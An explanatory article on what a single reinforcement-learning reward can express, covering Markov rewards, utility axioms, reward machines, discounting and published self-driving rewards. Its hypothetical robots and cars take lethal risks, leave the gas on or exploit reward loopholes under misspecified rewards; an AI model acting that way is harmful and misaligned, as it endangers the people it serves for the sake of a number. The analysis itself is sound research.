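# What a Single Reward Number Can Express: Ranking Harms, Indifference and Plural Values

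## Reward functions, preferences and what it means to express one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns how to act from a number, called the reward, that it receives after each action. The agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and chatbots. Designers have to express everything they want from the agent in that single number.

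A household robot sent to fetch tea might bring it, do nothing, scuff a wall, break someone's wrist or kill someone. Nearly everyone would rank these outcomes in that order, from best to worst, but the ranking does not determine how much lower the reward should be for a broken wrist than for a scuff, or for a death than for a broken wrist. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) observe in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that rewards work best when every outcome can be measured in a common unit such as money, time or energy, and that "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall" is already hard. Pricing a death is harder, since there is no repair bill to go by.

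The designer can fail in several distinct ways. There may be no reward function that captures what the designer wants. One may exist, but nobody can recover it from human judgements. Or the designer may write down a reward that is slightly wrong, and the agent does something terrible in maximising it. The first question is whether a suitable reward function exists, and answering it precisely requires some definitions.

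### Decision processes and returns

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment: the robot is in the kitchen, the kettle is full, a child is in the hallway. An *action* is what the robot does next. A transition function gives the probability of each following state, given the current state and action. The reward function *R* assigns one real number to each pair of state and action, and because it ignores everything that happened earlier it counts as a *Markov reward*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The last ingredient is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. The *return* of a course of events is the discounted sum

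G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Suppose that the reward is 10 for delivering tea, −2 for scuffing the wall, and 0 for everything else, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. On the quick route, the robot fills the cup, clips the wall, and delivers the tea on the third step, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.3. The careful route avoids the wall but takes one more step, and its return is higher, at 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. If γ is 0.5 instead, the quick route has the higher return, 1.5 against 1.25. The discount factor is therefore part of specifying the goal, just as the rewards are.

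When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected return. If the quick route scuffs the wall only half the time, its expected return (with γ back at 0.9) is 7.2, the average of 6.3 and 8.1, which is still slightly less than the careful route's return. An *optimal* policy is one with the highest expected return from the start, and the *policy order* is the ranking of all policies by expected return.

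In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed what is now called the reward hypothesis. It holds that any goal or purpose "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. If the hypothesis is true and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field. Sutton's wording doesn't specify what "well thought of" requires, and Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find the exact conditions under which the claim holds.

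### Three senses of "express"

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. They separate the question of what a task is from the question of which signal can convey it, which reinforcement learning usually treats as one. Reward is a candidate answer only to the second question. Whether it can convey the task depends on what Alice has in mind, which could be a best way of behaving, a ranking of all ways of behaving, or a ranking of everything that might happen, including risks.

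If Alice wants a robot to follow a policy that prescribes a definite action in each state, there is always a reward that makes that policy optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives one, which is 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. A robot that never deviates has a return of 0, and no policy can do better. But no Markov reward can make a random policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the only optimal one, because if the mixture is optimal then so is playing rock every time.

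The construction is less useful than it looks, since Alice must already know the right action in every state. She would like to attach numbers to tea and scuffs and let the robot work out the rest, in any house. Littman and colleagues built a small example in which that fails, and it can be adapted to the tea. One route scuffs the wall exactly once and then reaches the owner. The other is clean, except that with probability *p* the robot wedges itself against a wall and scuffs it forever. Alice wants the best chance of tea with no scuff at all, so the clean route is right for any *p* below 1. Suppose tea is worth 1, each step of scuffing carries a penalty of *r*, and γ is 0.8. Scuffing forever then carries a total penalty of *r*/(1 − 0.8) = 5*r*. At *p* = 0.1 the expected penalty on the clean route is 0.5*r*, against a certain penalty of *r* on the other, and any *r* above 0.16 makes the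 robot choose the clean route. At *p* = 0.3 the expected penalty is 1.5*r*, and no value of *r* works, because raising it only makes the clean route score worse against the other. Rewards of 0 and −1 for the right and wrong actions would still work, but only because Alice has solved the problem herself. Littman and colleagues instead give the decision process a memory of whether a scuff has already happened, so that only the first one counts.

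A task defined only by its best policy doesn't rank the other policies. Abel and colleagues show this with a small grid world that has a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start, since neither is optimal. The 0 and −1 reward has the same defect in the house, where it is dangerous. With γ at 0.9, a robot that stands still when it should be moving loses 1 at every step, for a return of −10. A robot that makes one wrong movement, breaks the owner's wrist, and then carries on exactly as prescribed loses no more than 1 in total. The reward therefore ranks the right policy first, but ranks breaking the owner's wrist above standing still.

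This matters mainly because, as Skalse and Abate point out, training usually cannot reach the optimal policy in complex environments such as robotics. The learning algorithm then selects among imperfect policies, so the reward has to rank those correctly too. Skalse and Abate therefore treat a task as an ordering of all policies, which is a much stronger requirement than getting the best one right.

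**Ordering all lotteries.** A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, for example a 99% chance of tea and a 1% chance of a scuff. Every policy produces a lottery over possible courses of events, so a ranking of lotteries yields a ranking of policies. A ranking of policies does not yield a ranking of all lotteries, because it covers only those the robot can bring about in one particular house. In an empty house nobody can get hurt, so a reward that ranked a death above a cup of tea would still order every available policy correctly. The same reward could order policies wrongly once the owner was home and could be hurt.

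Bowling and colleagues therefore state goals as preferences over lotteries on whole histories, before specifying any environment. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions; the robot's five outcomes are shorthand for five such histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, at every length beyond some point, the lottery over histories it produces is at least as good. The preferences can belong to the agent or to a designer who observes more than the agent does, and the theory is nearly the same either way. In the robot example, they are the designer's.

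### Four conditions on preferences

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, gave four axioms that determine when a single number can rank all lotteries correctly.

*Completeness* requires the designer to judge, for every pair of lotteries, either that one is better or that the two are equally good. The designer must be able to compare a scuff that is sure to happen with a one-in-a-million risk of a broken wrist. "I cannot compare them" is not a permitted answer, and the difference between that answer and "equally good" causes problems later.

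*Transitivity*, the least contentious of the four, rules out cycles. If doing nothing is at least as good as a scuff, and a scuff is at least as good as a broken wrist, then doing nothing is at least as good as a broken wrist.

*Independence* requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Suppose the designer prefers a scuff to a broken wrist, and two coins have the same chance of landing heads. Tails means tea on both coins, while heads means a scuff on one and a broken wrist on the other. The designer must prefer the coin with the scuff, however small the chance of heads, because the chance of tea is the same on both. In symbols, A is at least as good as B exactly when *p*A + (1 − *p*)C is at least as good as *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for any third lottery C and any *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Economists at first found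 this hard to accept, and Bowling and colleagues show that a designer who caps the expected amount of some harm can violate it.

Suppose the designer prefers tea to nothing, and nothing to a death. *Continuity* then requires some probability *p* at which the designer is indifferent between doing nothing and a lottery that gives tea with probability *p* and a death otherwise. So some risk of death, perhaps an extremely small one, is low enough to accept for a cup of tea. Many people find this conclusion repellent, although anyone who boils a kettle near other people seems to accept something like it. Of the four axioms, continuity is the one that the ranking of harms by severity depends on.

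### The utility theorem and the meaning of "7"

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that A is at least as good as B exactly when *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B), and the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms can therefore express them by giving each outcome a single number.

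If the death has utility 0 and tea has utility 1, the utility of any outcome in between is the probability of tea at which the designer is indifferent between that outcome and the tea-or-death lottery. For illustration, the first column below has break-even probabilities of 0.999999 for nothing, 0.999998 for a scuff and 0.999 for a broken wrist. Subtracting 0.999999 from each utility and multiplying by a million gives the second column, and adding 8 to the second gives the third.

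| Outcome | Death at 0, tea at 1 | Nothing at 0, tea at 1 | Second column plus 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Nothing | 0.999999 | 0 | 8 |
| Scuffed wall | 0.999998 | −1 | 7 |
| Broken wrist | 0.999 | −999 | −991 |
| Death | 0 | −999,999 | −999,991 |

The three columns rank every lottery identically. By the theorem's uniqueness clause, if *u* represents the preferences, the functions that also represent them are exactly those of the form *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive and *b* is any number. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself. In the last column, which adds 8 to the second, 7 stands for a scuffed wall. If we added 6 instead, 7 would stand for a cup of tea. Abel and Ho compare rewards to words, which carry meaning only through what they refer to. A reward refers to a preference.

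Rescaling does preserve comparisons between gaps. In every column, the step from nothing down to a scuff is as large as the step from tea down to nothing. This claim can be stated without numbers, as Bowling and colleagues show for the general case. It means that the designer is indifferent between doing nothing and a fair coin toss between tea and a scuff. A utility can give this kind of meaning to the statement that one harm is "much worse" than another.

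Adding the same constant to the value of every whole history preserves their ranking, but adding a constant to the reward at each step can change it when histories differ in length. Suppose the episode in the earlier calculation ends when the tea arrives, and we subtract 2 from every reward. The quick route, which has three steps, falls from 6.3 to 0.88. The careful route has four steps, so it loses more, falling from 7.29 to about 0.41. The robot now takes the quick route and scuffs the wall. If both episodes ran forever, the subtraction would lower both totals equally and the routes would keep their order.

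People routinely break the axioms, as Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others documented at length, so it is fair to ask whether these results apply to them. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from pursuing it consistently. This reply works for a designer who thinks through what the robot should do. It is weaker when engineers infer the reward from people's choices, because the data then contain the inconsistencies.

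A utility function over histories does not guarantee a reward function of the usual Markov kind. The designer can always reward the robot at each step by the amount that step raises the utility of the history so far, and these rewards sum to the total change in utility. But if a second scuff on a wall matters less than the first, the reward for scuffing depends on what happened before, and in general it can depend on the entire history. A Markov reward cannot depend on earlier events, so one exists only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom.

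## Which preferences a single Markov reward can represent

The fifth axiom concerns how preferences carry over time, and it is easier to understand after seeing some tasks that no Markov reward can convey. Abel and colleagues let their designer, Alice, state a task in any of three forms. She can name a *set of acceptable policies*, and the reward must give every acceptable policy a higher return than every other policy. In the stricter version, which they treat as standard, the acceptable policies must also tie. She can give a *policy ordering*, which places some policies above, below or level with others and may leave the rest unranked. Finally, she can give a *trajectory ordering*, which ranks courses of events of some fixed length. For example, she can ask the agent to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty. A reward function *realises*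 the task in an environment when its returns from the starting state agree with everything Alice specified.

The environments have finitely many states and actions, the policies never randomise, and the discount factor is part of the environment. Under these assumptions, Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three forms of task, some pairs of environment and task have no Markov reward function that realises the task. Abel and Ho restate the result informally as holding in *any* finite environment. The original proof doesn't establish this stronger claim, which is false in the smallest environments. If the robot is always in the same state, a policy is a choice of one action, and a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest realises any set of acceptable policies Alice names.

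### The two-window problem

Suppose the robot walks through the kitchen and then the hall, and in each room it either opens the window (action 1) or shuts it (action 2). The owner wants exactly one window open, since two make a draught and none leaves the house stuffy. The state records only which room the robot is in. Write V₁₂ for the return of the policy that opens the kitchen window and shuts the hall window, and name the other three returns in the same way. Every return is a sum of one term from each room, for example

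V₁₂ = R(kitchen, 1) + γR(hall, 2)

and it follows that

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁

because both sides contain the same four terms. If policies 12 and 21 each had a higher return than 11 and 22, the right-hand side would be larger than the left, which is impossible. A reward for opening windows makes the robot open both, and a penalty makes it shut both. Rewarding it for opening the kitchen window and penalising it for opening the hall window puts one acceptable policy first and the other last.

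Abel and colleagues prove their theorem with this pattern, using two states with two actions. The pattern covers all three forms of task, because Alice can ask for the set containing 12 and 21, for an ordering with those two on top, or for the matching two-step trajectories. Neither choosing a different discount factor nor changing how the actions move the agent between the two states makes these tasks expressible.

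Their proofs also contain a more general test. From any policy, it is possible to reach an optimal policy by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the return. If a reward realises Alice's set, the optimal policy is in the set, and a series of such changes that starts from an acceptable policy never leaves it. So a chain of acceptable policies, each differing from the next in one state, must connect any two members of the set. The two window policies differ in both rooms, and the only policies between them open both windows or neither, so Alice's set fails the test.

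The same test rules out some tasks that sound simple, such as crossing a grid while always moving in the same direction, whichever that is. If the state is the robot's position, there are four acceptable policies (always left, always up and so on), and every policy between two of them mixes directions. In a summary of the work on Google DeepMind's site, Abel and colleagues give the example of going all the way round a grid, clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which cannot be determined from its position.

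A reward can also fail to capture a preference about states that the robot never reaches. Suppose the task is to stay upstairs and, in the cellar, to keep the lights on. A rival policy also stays upstairs, but would switch the lights off if it were in the cellar. Neither policy ever enters the cellar, so no reward can give the right one a strictly higher return. This is less worrying than the windows example. If Alice cares about the cellar because somebody might carry the robot there, she can include that small chance in the environment. The robot then sometimes ends up in the cellar, and a reward can separate the two policies.

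### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

For any one environment and task, an efficient procedure settles the matter. Abel and colleagues first compute, for each relevant policy π, how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The return of the policy is then the sum of ρ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all pairs of state and action. Since the ρ values are known and the rewards are not, "this policy beats that one" becomes a linear inequality in the rewards. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under such inequalities, can then search for rewards that put a positive margin between the acceptable policies and the policies they must beat. If no positive margin is possible, no suitable reward exists. This is the case in the windows example, where the inequalities contradict each other.

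Comparing every acceptable policy with every other policy would take far too long. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 policies. Because of the chain argument, we only need to check the policies one step outside the acceptable set. In this example, there are 20 of them if a single policy is acceptable. For a policy ordering, the work grows with the number of comparisons Alice lists, which can be enormous for a complete ranking.

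The method depends on being able to use any real number as a reward. Abel and colleagues show that when Alice orders policies and must pick each reward from a finite list, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it. A designer who sorts outcomes into a few fixed reward levels for simplicity would therefore make the search harder.

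To see how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues ran the procedure in small environments, typically with four states, three actions and γ at 0.95. For each setting they drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, and counted how many a Markov reward could realise. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, the size of the set and how much its policies differed. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could realise some of the tasks. The share of realisable tasks fell as the sets grew larger and as their policies differed more, which fits the chain argument, although they caution that these trends may be specific to the environments they picked.

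They take this as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just manufactured corner cases. The experiment gives some support for that, but people do not choose tasks by drawing policies at random. A person who accepts two ways of making tea will usually accept many mixtures of them, and random sets have no such structure. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how often a real designer would run into the problem.

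A second experiment used the procedure to design a reward. An agent moves around a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, and on 35% of its moves it slips sideways. The two acceptable policies are extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent heads in a safe direction and relies on slipping to make progress. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies under the designed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. According to the paper, neither behaviour is better in itself, but someone who used +1 and −1 out of habit would have chosen how the agent deals with fire without meaning to.

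**Several environments.** A designer would like one reward that works in every house. For a finite list of environments, she can pool all the inequalities in one linear program, but that program may have no solution even when each environment's own program does. Abel and colleagues give an example with two rooms, A and B, where the task is to take action 1 in A and action 2 in B. In the first house, action 1 keeps the robot where it is and action 2 sends it to the other room. In the second, the effects are swapped. A robot doing the task therefore ends up staying in A in the first house and in B in the second, and a reward that depends only on the room cannot favour both.

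This example fails if the reward may also depend on the action, because 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for the other then works in both houses. The authors suspect that similar cases exist for such rewards, and the windows are an example. Suppose the owner likes fresh air, so that opening both windows is best, opening neither is worst, and opening only the kitchen window is as good as opening only the hall window. Let *k* be the extra reward for opening the kitchen window rather than shutting it, and *h* the same for the hall. In a house where the robot enters the kitchen first, the tie requires *k* = γ*h*. In a house where it enters the hall first, the tie requires *h* = γ*k*. With γ below 1, both hold only if *k* and *h* are zero, and then opening both windows is no better than opening neither. Discounting causes this conflict, and with γ at 1 a single reward would work in both houses.

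### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories, so they do not have to fit a reward to each house. Their fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, concerns what happens to a preference when the same event comes first in both options. Let *t* be a transition, meaning one observation and one action, and let *t*·A be the lottery A with *t* placed in front of every history in it. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires

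u(*t*·A) − u(*t*·B) = γ(*t*) × [u(A) − u(B)]

So putting *t* first multiplies the gap between A and B by a factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, which can differ from one transition to another but must be the same for every pair A and B. Bowling and colleagues state this without utilities, by moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + γ(*t*), which turns each side into a lottery:

1/(1 + γ(*t*)) · (*t*·A) + γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(*t*)) · (*t*·B) + γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*)) · A

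The sign ~ means that the designer is indifferent between the two.

When γ(*t*) is 1, each lottery is a fair coin. Let *t* be a scuffed wall, A a delivered cup of tea and B a broken wrist. On the first coin, heads is a scuff followed by tea and tails is a broken wrist. On the second, heads is tea and tails is a scuff followed by a broken wrist. Both coins give an even chance of each event. They differ only in whether the scuff comes before the tea or the broken wrist, and the axiom requires the designer to be indifferent between them. A designer who would rather not have both troubles on the same day prefers the first coin, which violates the axiom.

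With the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already in place, Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the fifth if and only if there are a reward r(*t*) and a discount γ(*t*) such that

u(*t*·h) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*)u(h)

for every history h. The main step of the proof is short. Give the empty history utility 0, call the utility of *t* alone its reward, and let B in the axiom be the empty history. The equation follows at once. Applied over and over, it produces the discounted sum of rewards from which reinforcement learning starts.

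The empty history fixes the zero point, so the designer can multiply all rewards by a positive number without changing the preferences they represent, but can no longer add a constant. This agrees with the earlier example, where subtracting 2 from every reward sent the robot along the wall.

The discount here may vary between transitions, whereas the standard decision process has one fixed γ. A variable discount can make a second scuff matter less than the first. If one scuff has utility −1 and two have −1.5, the equation gives γ(scuff) = 0.5, because −1.5 = −1 + 0.5 × (−1). But the same factor applies to everything else that follows a scuff. A broken wrist has utility −999 by itself, while a scuff followed by a broken wrist has −1 + 0.5 × (−999) = −500.5, so a robot that could not avoid breaking someone's wrist would do better to scuff the wall first. A designer who finds this absurd has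 preferences that no Markov reward can represent, at least while the state does not record earlier scuffs.

Bowling and colleagues use their conditions to explain both failures that Abel and colleagues found. The cellar case conflicts with their assumption that a designer ranks policies by the histories they produce, since neither policy ever enters the cellar. The designer's preferences about the windows violate the fifth axiom. After opening the kitchen window, she prefers a shut hall window to an open one, and after shutting the kitchen window, she prefers the reverse. Since γ(*t*) cannot be negative, the first preference requires a shut hall window to be better in itself, and the second requires it to be worse.

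The fifth axiom excludes goals in which the worth of an act depends on what came before, but harms can be ranked by severity without that dependence. If the designer thinks a broken wrist is worse than a scuff by the same amount whatever happened earlier, the problem with the windows does not arise.

### Putting the past into the state

One reply is that the state was badly chosen. If the robot's state includes whether the kitchen window is open, the hall splits into two states, and a reward of 1 for doing the opposite in the hall from what it did in the kitchen solves the problem. For the task of moving in a constant direction, the state must include the direction of the last move. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (2022), suggest using their procedure to check the choice of state, because when it finds no reward, the state may be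 leaving out something the task depends on.

If the state contains the whole history, the fifth axiom is no longer needed, because the history-dependent reward that the first four axioms guarantee becomes a Markov reward. But the number of states becomes very large. With ten possible transitions per step, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, and a robot that never returns to the same state cannot learn from repetition. Bowling and colleagues add that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute such a reward.

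A designer will therefore want to keep only the part of the past that matters. Computer scientists do this with *reward machines*, memories with a finite number of settings that change as events occur and determine which reward applies. The number of settings can still grow quickly, since recording whether the robot has scuffed each of ten walls makes the state space 1,024 times as large. The designer also has to work out in advance which past events bear on the goal, which requires some of the moral or practical thinking she may have hoped to avoid by using a reward.

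Whether the agent can see the memory also matters. Suppose the designer knows which windows are open and sets the reward accordingly, but the robot sees only the room it is in. If it tries both kitchen actions equally often at first, shutting the hall window and opening it are each rewarded half the time. A simple learning algorithm that keeps one average for each room and action will then have the same average for both, even though the reward expresses the goal perfectly.

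Memory does not help when preferences break the other axioms. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If its goal is a high average total with a heavy penalty for variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. If the state includes the first payoff, a Markov reward can make that policy optimal, but it cannot in general reproduce the penalised ranking of lotteries. With a penalty of twice the variance, a fair coin between totals of 0 and 2 scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than a certain 0. Independence requires the coin to be better, since 2 is better than 0, whether or not the agent remembers the past. Memory also does not help with goals that cap an expected amount of harm, which violate independence and continuity, or with a designer who cannot compare two outcomes.

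### Other ways of stating an objective

If Markov rewards have limits, another formalism might express goals better. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues) compares every ordered pair of seventeen formalisms. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The comparison assumes a constant discount factor and policies that may randomise but depend only on the current state.

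Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, but they cannot match every other language. Among reward machines and four alternatives to them, each can express some ranking that the other four cannot:

| Way of stating the objective | What determines a policy's score | Something it can or cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Discounted rewards that depend on a finite memory | Can make a reward depend on certain past events; cannot make the score jump after a tiny change in policy |
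| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a true-or-false statement about the whole course of events holds | Can require that something never happens; cannot strictly rank three certain outcomes |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Can make the score jump; cannot register anything that happens only near the start |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Rewards plus a term for how the policy spreads its choices over actions | Can make random play strictly best |
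| Function of the expected return | The expected return, put through any formula | Can ask for a 50% chance of success and be indifferent to more |

A tiny change in risk can make the probability of keeping a rule such as "never scuff a wall" jump from 0 to 1. If a robot runs forever with a one-in-a-million chance of a scuff at each step, it will eventually scuff the wall, so the probability is 0. If that chance is exactly zero, the probability is 1. A discounted return barely changes between the two cases. Temporal logic's sensitivity to small risks may appeal to anyone worried about serious harm, but a statement that is only true or false cannot rank a scuff as better than a broken wrist and a broken wrist as better than a death. The long-run average is instead too insensitive, since a death in the first minute leaves it unchanged if everything afterwards goes on as before.

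Subramani and colleagues also prove that any way of scoring whole histories of events can be written as a function of an ordinary discounted return, if the designer chooses rewards and a discount that give every history a different return. For example, with γ at 0.1, each kind of event could have its own digit, with 0 for nothing, 1 for tea and 2 for a scuff. A scuff, then nothing, then tea gives 2.01, and anyone who knows the code can recover the history from that number. A formula can then assign the history whatever score the designer likes. A single number can therefore encode a whole history, and the standard method is limited because the agent must maximise the plain average of that number. Subramani and colleagues point out that the formula may need to be wildly irregular, which limits the practical value of the result.

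They suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive languages in general, and they argue that none of the seventeen is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They did not study this trade-off systematically. Going beyond Markov rewards doesn't always rule out the usual methods. Abel and Ho list risk-sensitive and constrained goals as more expressive than Markov reward, but these can still be handled with dynamic programming, which works out the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it.

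Abel and Ho also point to a more recent extension by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), in which the agent keeps a running total, or *stock*, alongside the state. This suits goals that require keeping a total within a range. If the robot should give the garden between 20 and 30 litres of water a day, another litre is useful when it has poured 10 and harmful when it has poured 30, so a reward that depends only on the robot's location cannot represent the goal. A running total is far smaller than a full history, but it helps only when nothing else about the past matters.

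## Ranking harms by severity: the exchange rates and risks a number implies

A designer can give numbers to any finite ranking of harms by listing the outcomes from worst to best and counting upwards, with the same number for ties. For the robot, the numbers might be 1 for tea, 0 for nothing, −1 for a scuff, −2 for a broken wrist and −3 for a death. These numbers are *ordinal*, meaning that only their order carries information, so any others in the same order would work equally well.

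An agent that maximises expected return multiplies the numbers by probabilities, so its choices depend on the gaps between the numbers as well as their order. Numbers used this way are *cardinal*. If an attempt to make tea ends in a death with probability *p* and in tea otherwise, its expected return is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−3), or 1 − 4*p*. This exceeds the 0 for doing nothing whenever *p* is below a quarter. The robot would therefore make tea at a 24% risk of killing its owner, even though the designer ranked every outcome correctly.

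The designer therefore has to choose the gaps as well. Let tea be worth 1, nothing 0, a scuff −0.1 and a death −D. The robot is indifferent between trying and not trying when (1 − *p*) − *p*D = 0, which gives the break-even probability

p = 1/(1 + D)

More generally, if the good outcome is worth G, the safe option S and the harm H, the break-even probability of harm is (G − S)/(G − H). With D at one million, the robot attempts the tea when the risk of death is below about one in a million. Even at this threshold, a fleet of 10,000 such robots, each making five cups a day at just under that risk per cup, would kill someone about every 20 days.

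The same number also sets exchange rates. Leaving discounting aside, a death now counts for as much as a million cups of tea or ten million scuffs, and the robot would cause a death if that were the only way to prevent more than ten million scuffs. Changing D to fix one of these rates changes the others. Suppose a broken wrist is worth −1,000, and the designer raises D to a billion because a one-in-a-million risk of death is too high for a cup of tea. A death then counts for as much as a million broken wrists instead of a thousand. Before the change, the robot would take a 1-in-500,000 risk of killing someone to avoid a certainty of breaking their wrist, but now it would break the wrist to avoid that risk.

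### Harm that comes later

Discounting weakens even a very large penalty. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty for a death *n* steps away is 0.99ⁿ × D. If D is one million, this falls to 1, the value of a cup of tea now, at about 1,375 steps, or 23 minutes if each step lasts a second. A robot maximizing this reward would leave the gas on if that let it make tea at once, even if it knew the gas would kill its owner in half an hour.

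Raising the penalty D does little to lengthen the delay at which a death weighs the same as a cup of tea. That delay is ln D / (−ln γ) steps, so making D a thousand times larger adds only 687 steps, or less than 12 minutes. With the original D, raising γ to 0.999 extends the delay to nearly four hours. The delay also depends on the length of a step. At ten steps per second, the original 1,375 steps last a little over two minutes.

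Designers may choose the discount factor γ for reasons other than a belief that later harms matter less. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that engineers commonly discount to help the learning algorithm, and that a task with a definite end is usually thought to need no discounting at all. A γ chosen to make training work can then determine how much a death in half an hour counts.

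### Asking about severity without numbers

A designer who cannot say what D should be may still be able to compare risks. The earlier coin toss between tea and a scuff compared two gaps in this way, and the same works for any four outcomes. If a fair coin between A and D is exactly as good as a fair coin between B and C, then A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D. (Here D is an outcome, not the penalty.)

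Suppose a designer is choosing between two fair coin flips. The first leads to either a scuffed wall or a broken wrist, and the second leads to either a cracked window or a bruise. If she prefers the second, she judges that going from a bruise to a broken wrist is a bigger step than going from a scuffed wall to a cracked window, so she has compared differences in severity without giving any harm a number.

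With weighted coins, like those in Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, she can also say that one gap is several times as large as another. Suppose the gap between a broken wrist and a death is 999 times the gap between no injury and a broken wrist. Then a certain broken wrist is as bad as a one-in-a-thousand risk of death.

Knox and colleagues compare a self-driving taxi that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. A reward proportional to the distance covered ranks the two equally, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the taxi that cancels. To them, half a journey is therefore worth less than half as much as a whole one.

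The most important comparisons are difficult because they involve tiny probabilities. The designer can avoid some of them by working in stages, for example by comparing a scuff with a broken wrist and then a broken wrist with a death. But multiplying the ratios also multiplies their errors. If both ratios are three times too large, the final ratio of scuffs to deaths is nine times too large.

Asking people only which harms are worse is easier, but it doesn't show how much worse they are. *UtilityBench* (2026), a test that weighs language models' errors by their consequences, compared human and machine judgements of severity on 1,500 records. The 25 human annotators picked the best and worst items from small sets. The rank correlation between the human and machine orderings was 0.71, where 1 means an identical order, and it rose as the researchers pooled more judgements. A rank correlation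 measures only agreement about order. Two judges could score 1 even if one thought a death was as bad as ten scuffs and the other thought it was as bad as ten million.

### What published driving rewards imply

Engineers who train self-driving cars by reinforcement learning have to weigh collisions against progress, and anyone can work out the exchange rate between the two from their published reward functions. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on autonomous driving and studied ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they had to write to the researchers, because only one paper fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending a trip.

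"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight checks for reward functions. Four of them detect definite faults. A reward fails these if it rewards a way of driving rather than a result, ranks outcomes wrongly, tolerates the wrong level of risk, or contains a loophole that the agent learns to exploit. The other four detect warning signs, such as leaving out something that matters or counting the same harm twice.

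Knox and colleagues checked the ranking by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, so the fairer count is six out of eight. Five of the nine are below.

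| Task and main source of reward | Penalty for a collision | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, distance covered | 0.00002 for total damage | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, speed | 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Highway driving, speed and overtaking | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Crossing an intersection, arrival | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
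| Driving through a crowd, arriving quickly | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

In the first three rows, the collision penalty is tiny compared with the reward for moving. The car gets 60 points for every tenth of a second it drives at 60 km/h, so a penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian cancels less than two tenths of a second of driving at that speed. A collision also ends the trip, so the car loses any reward it would have received afterwards. This loss gives it a reason to avoid collisions, but no reason to stay parked when driving is likely to cause one.

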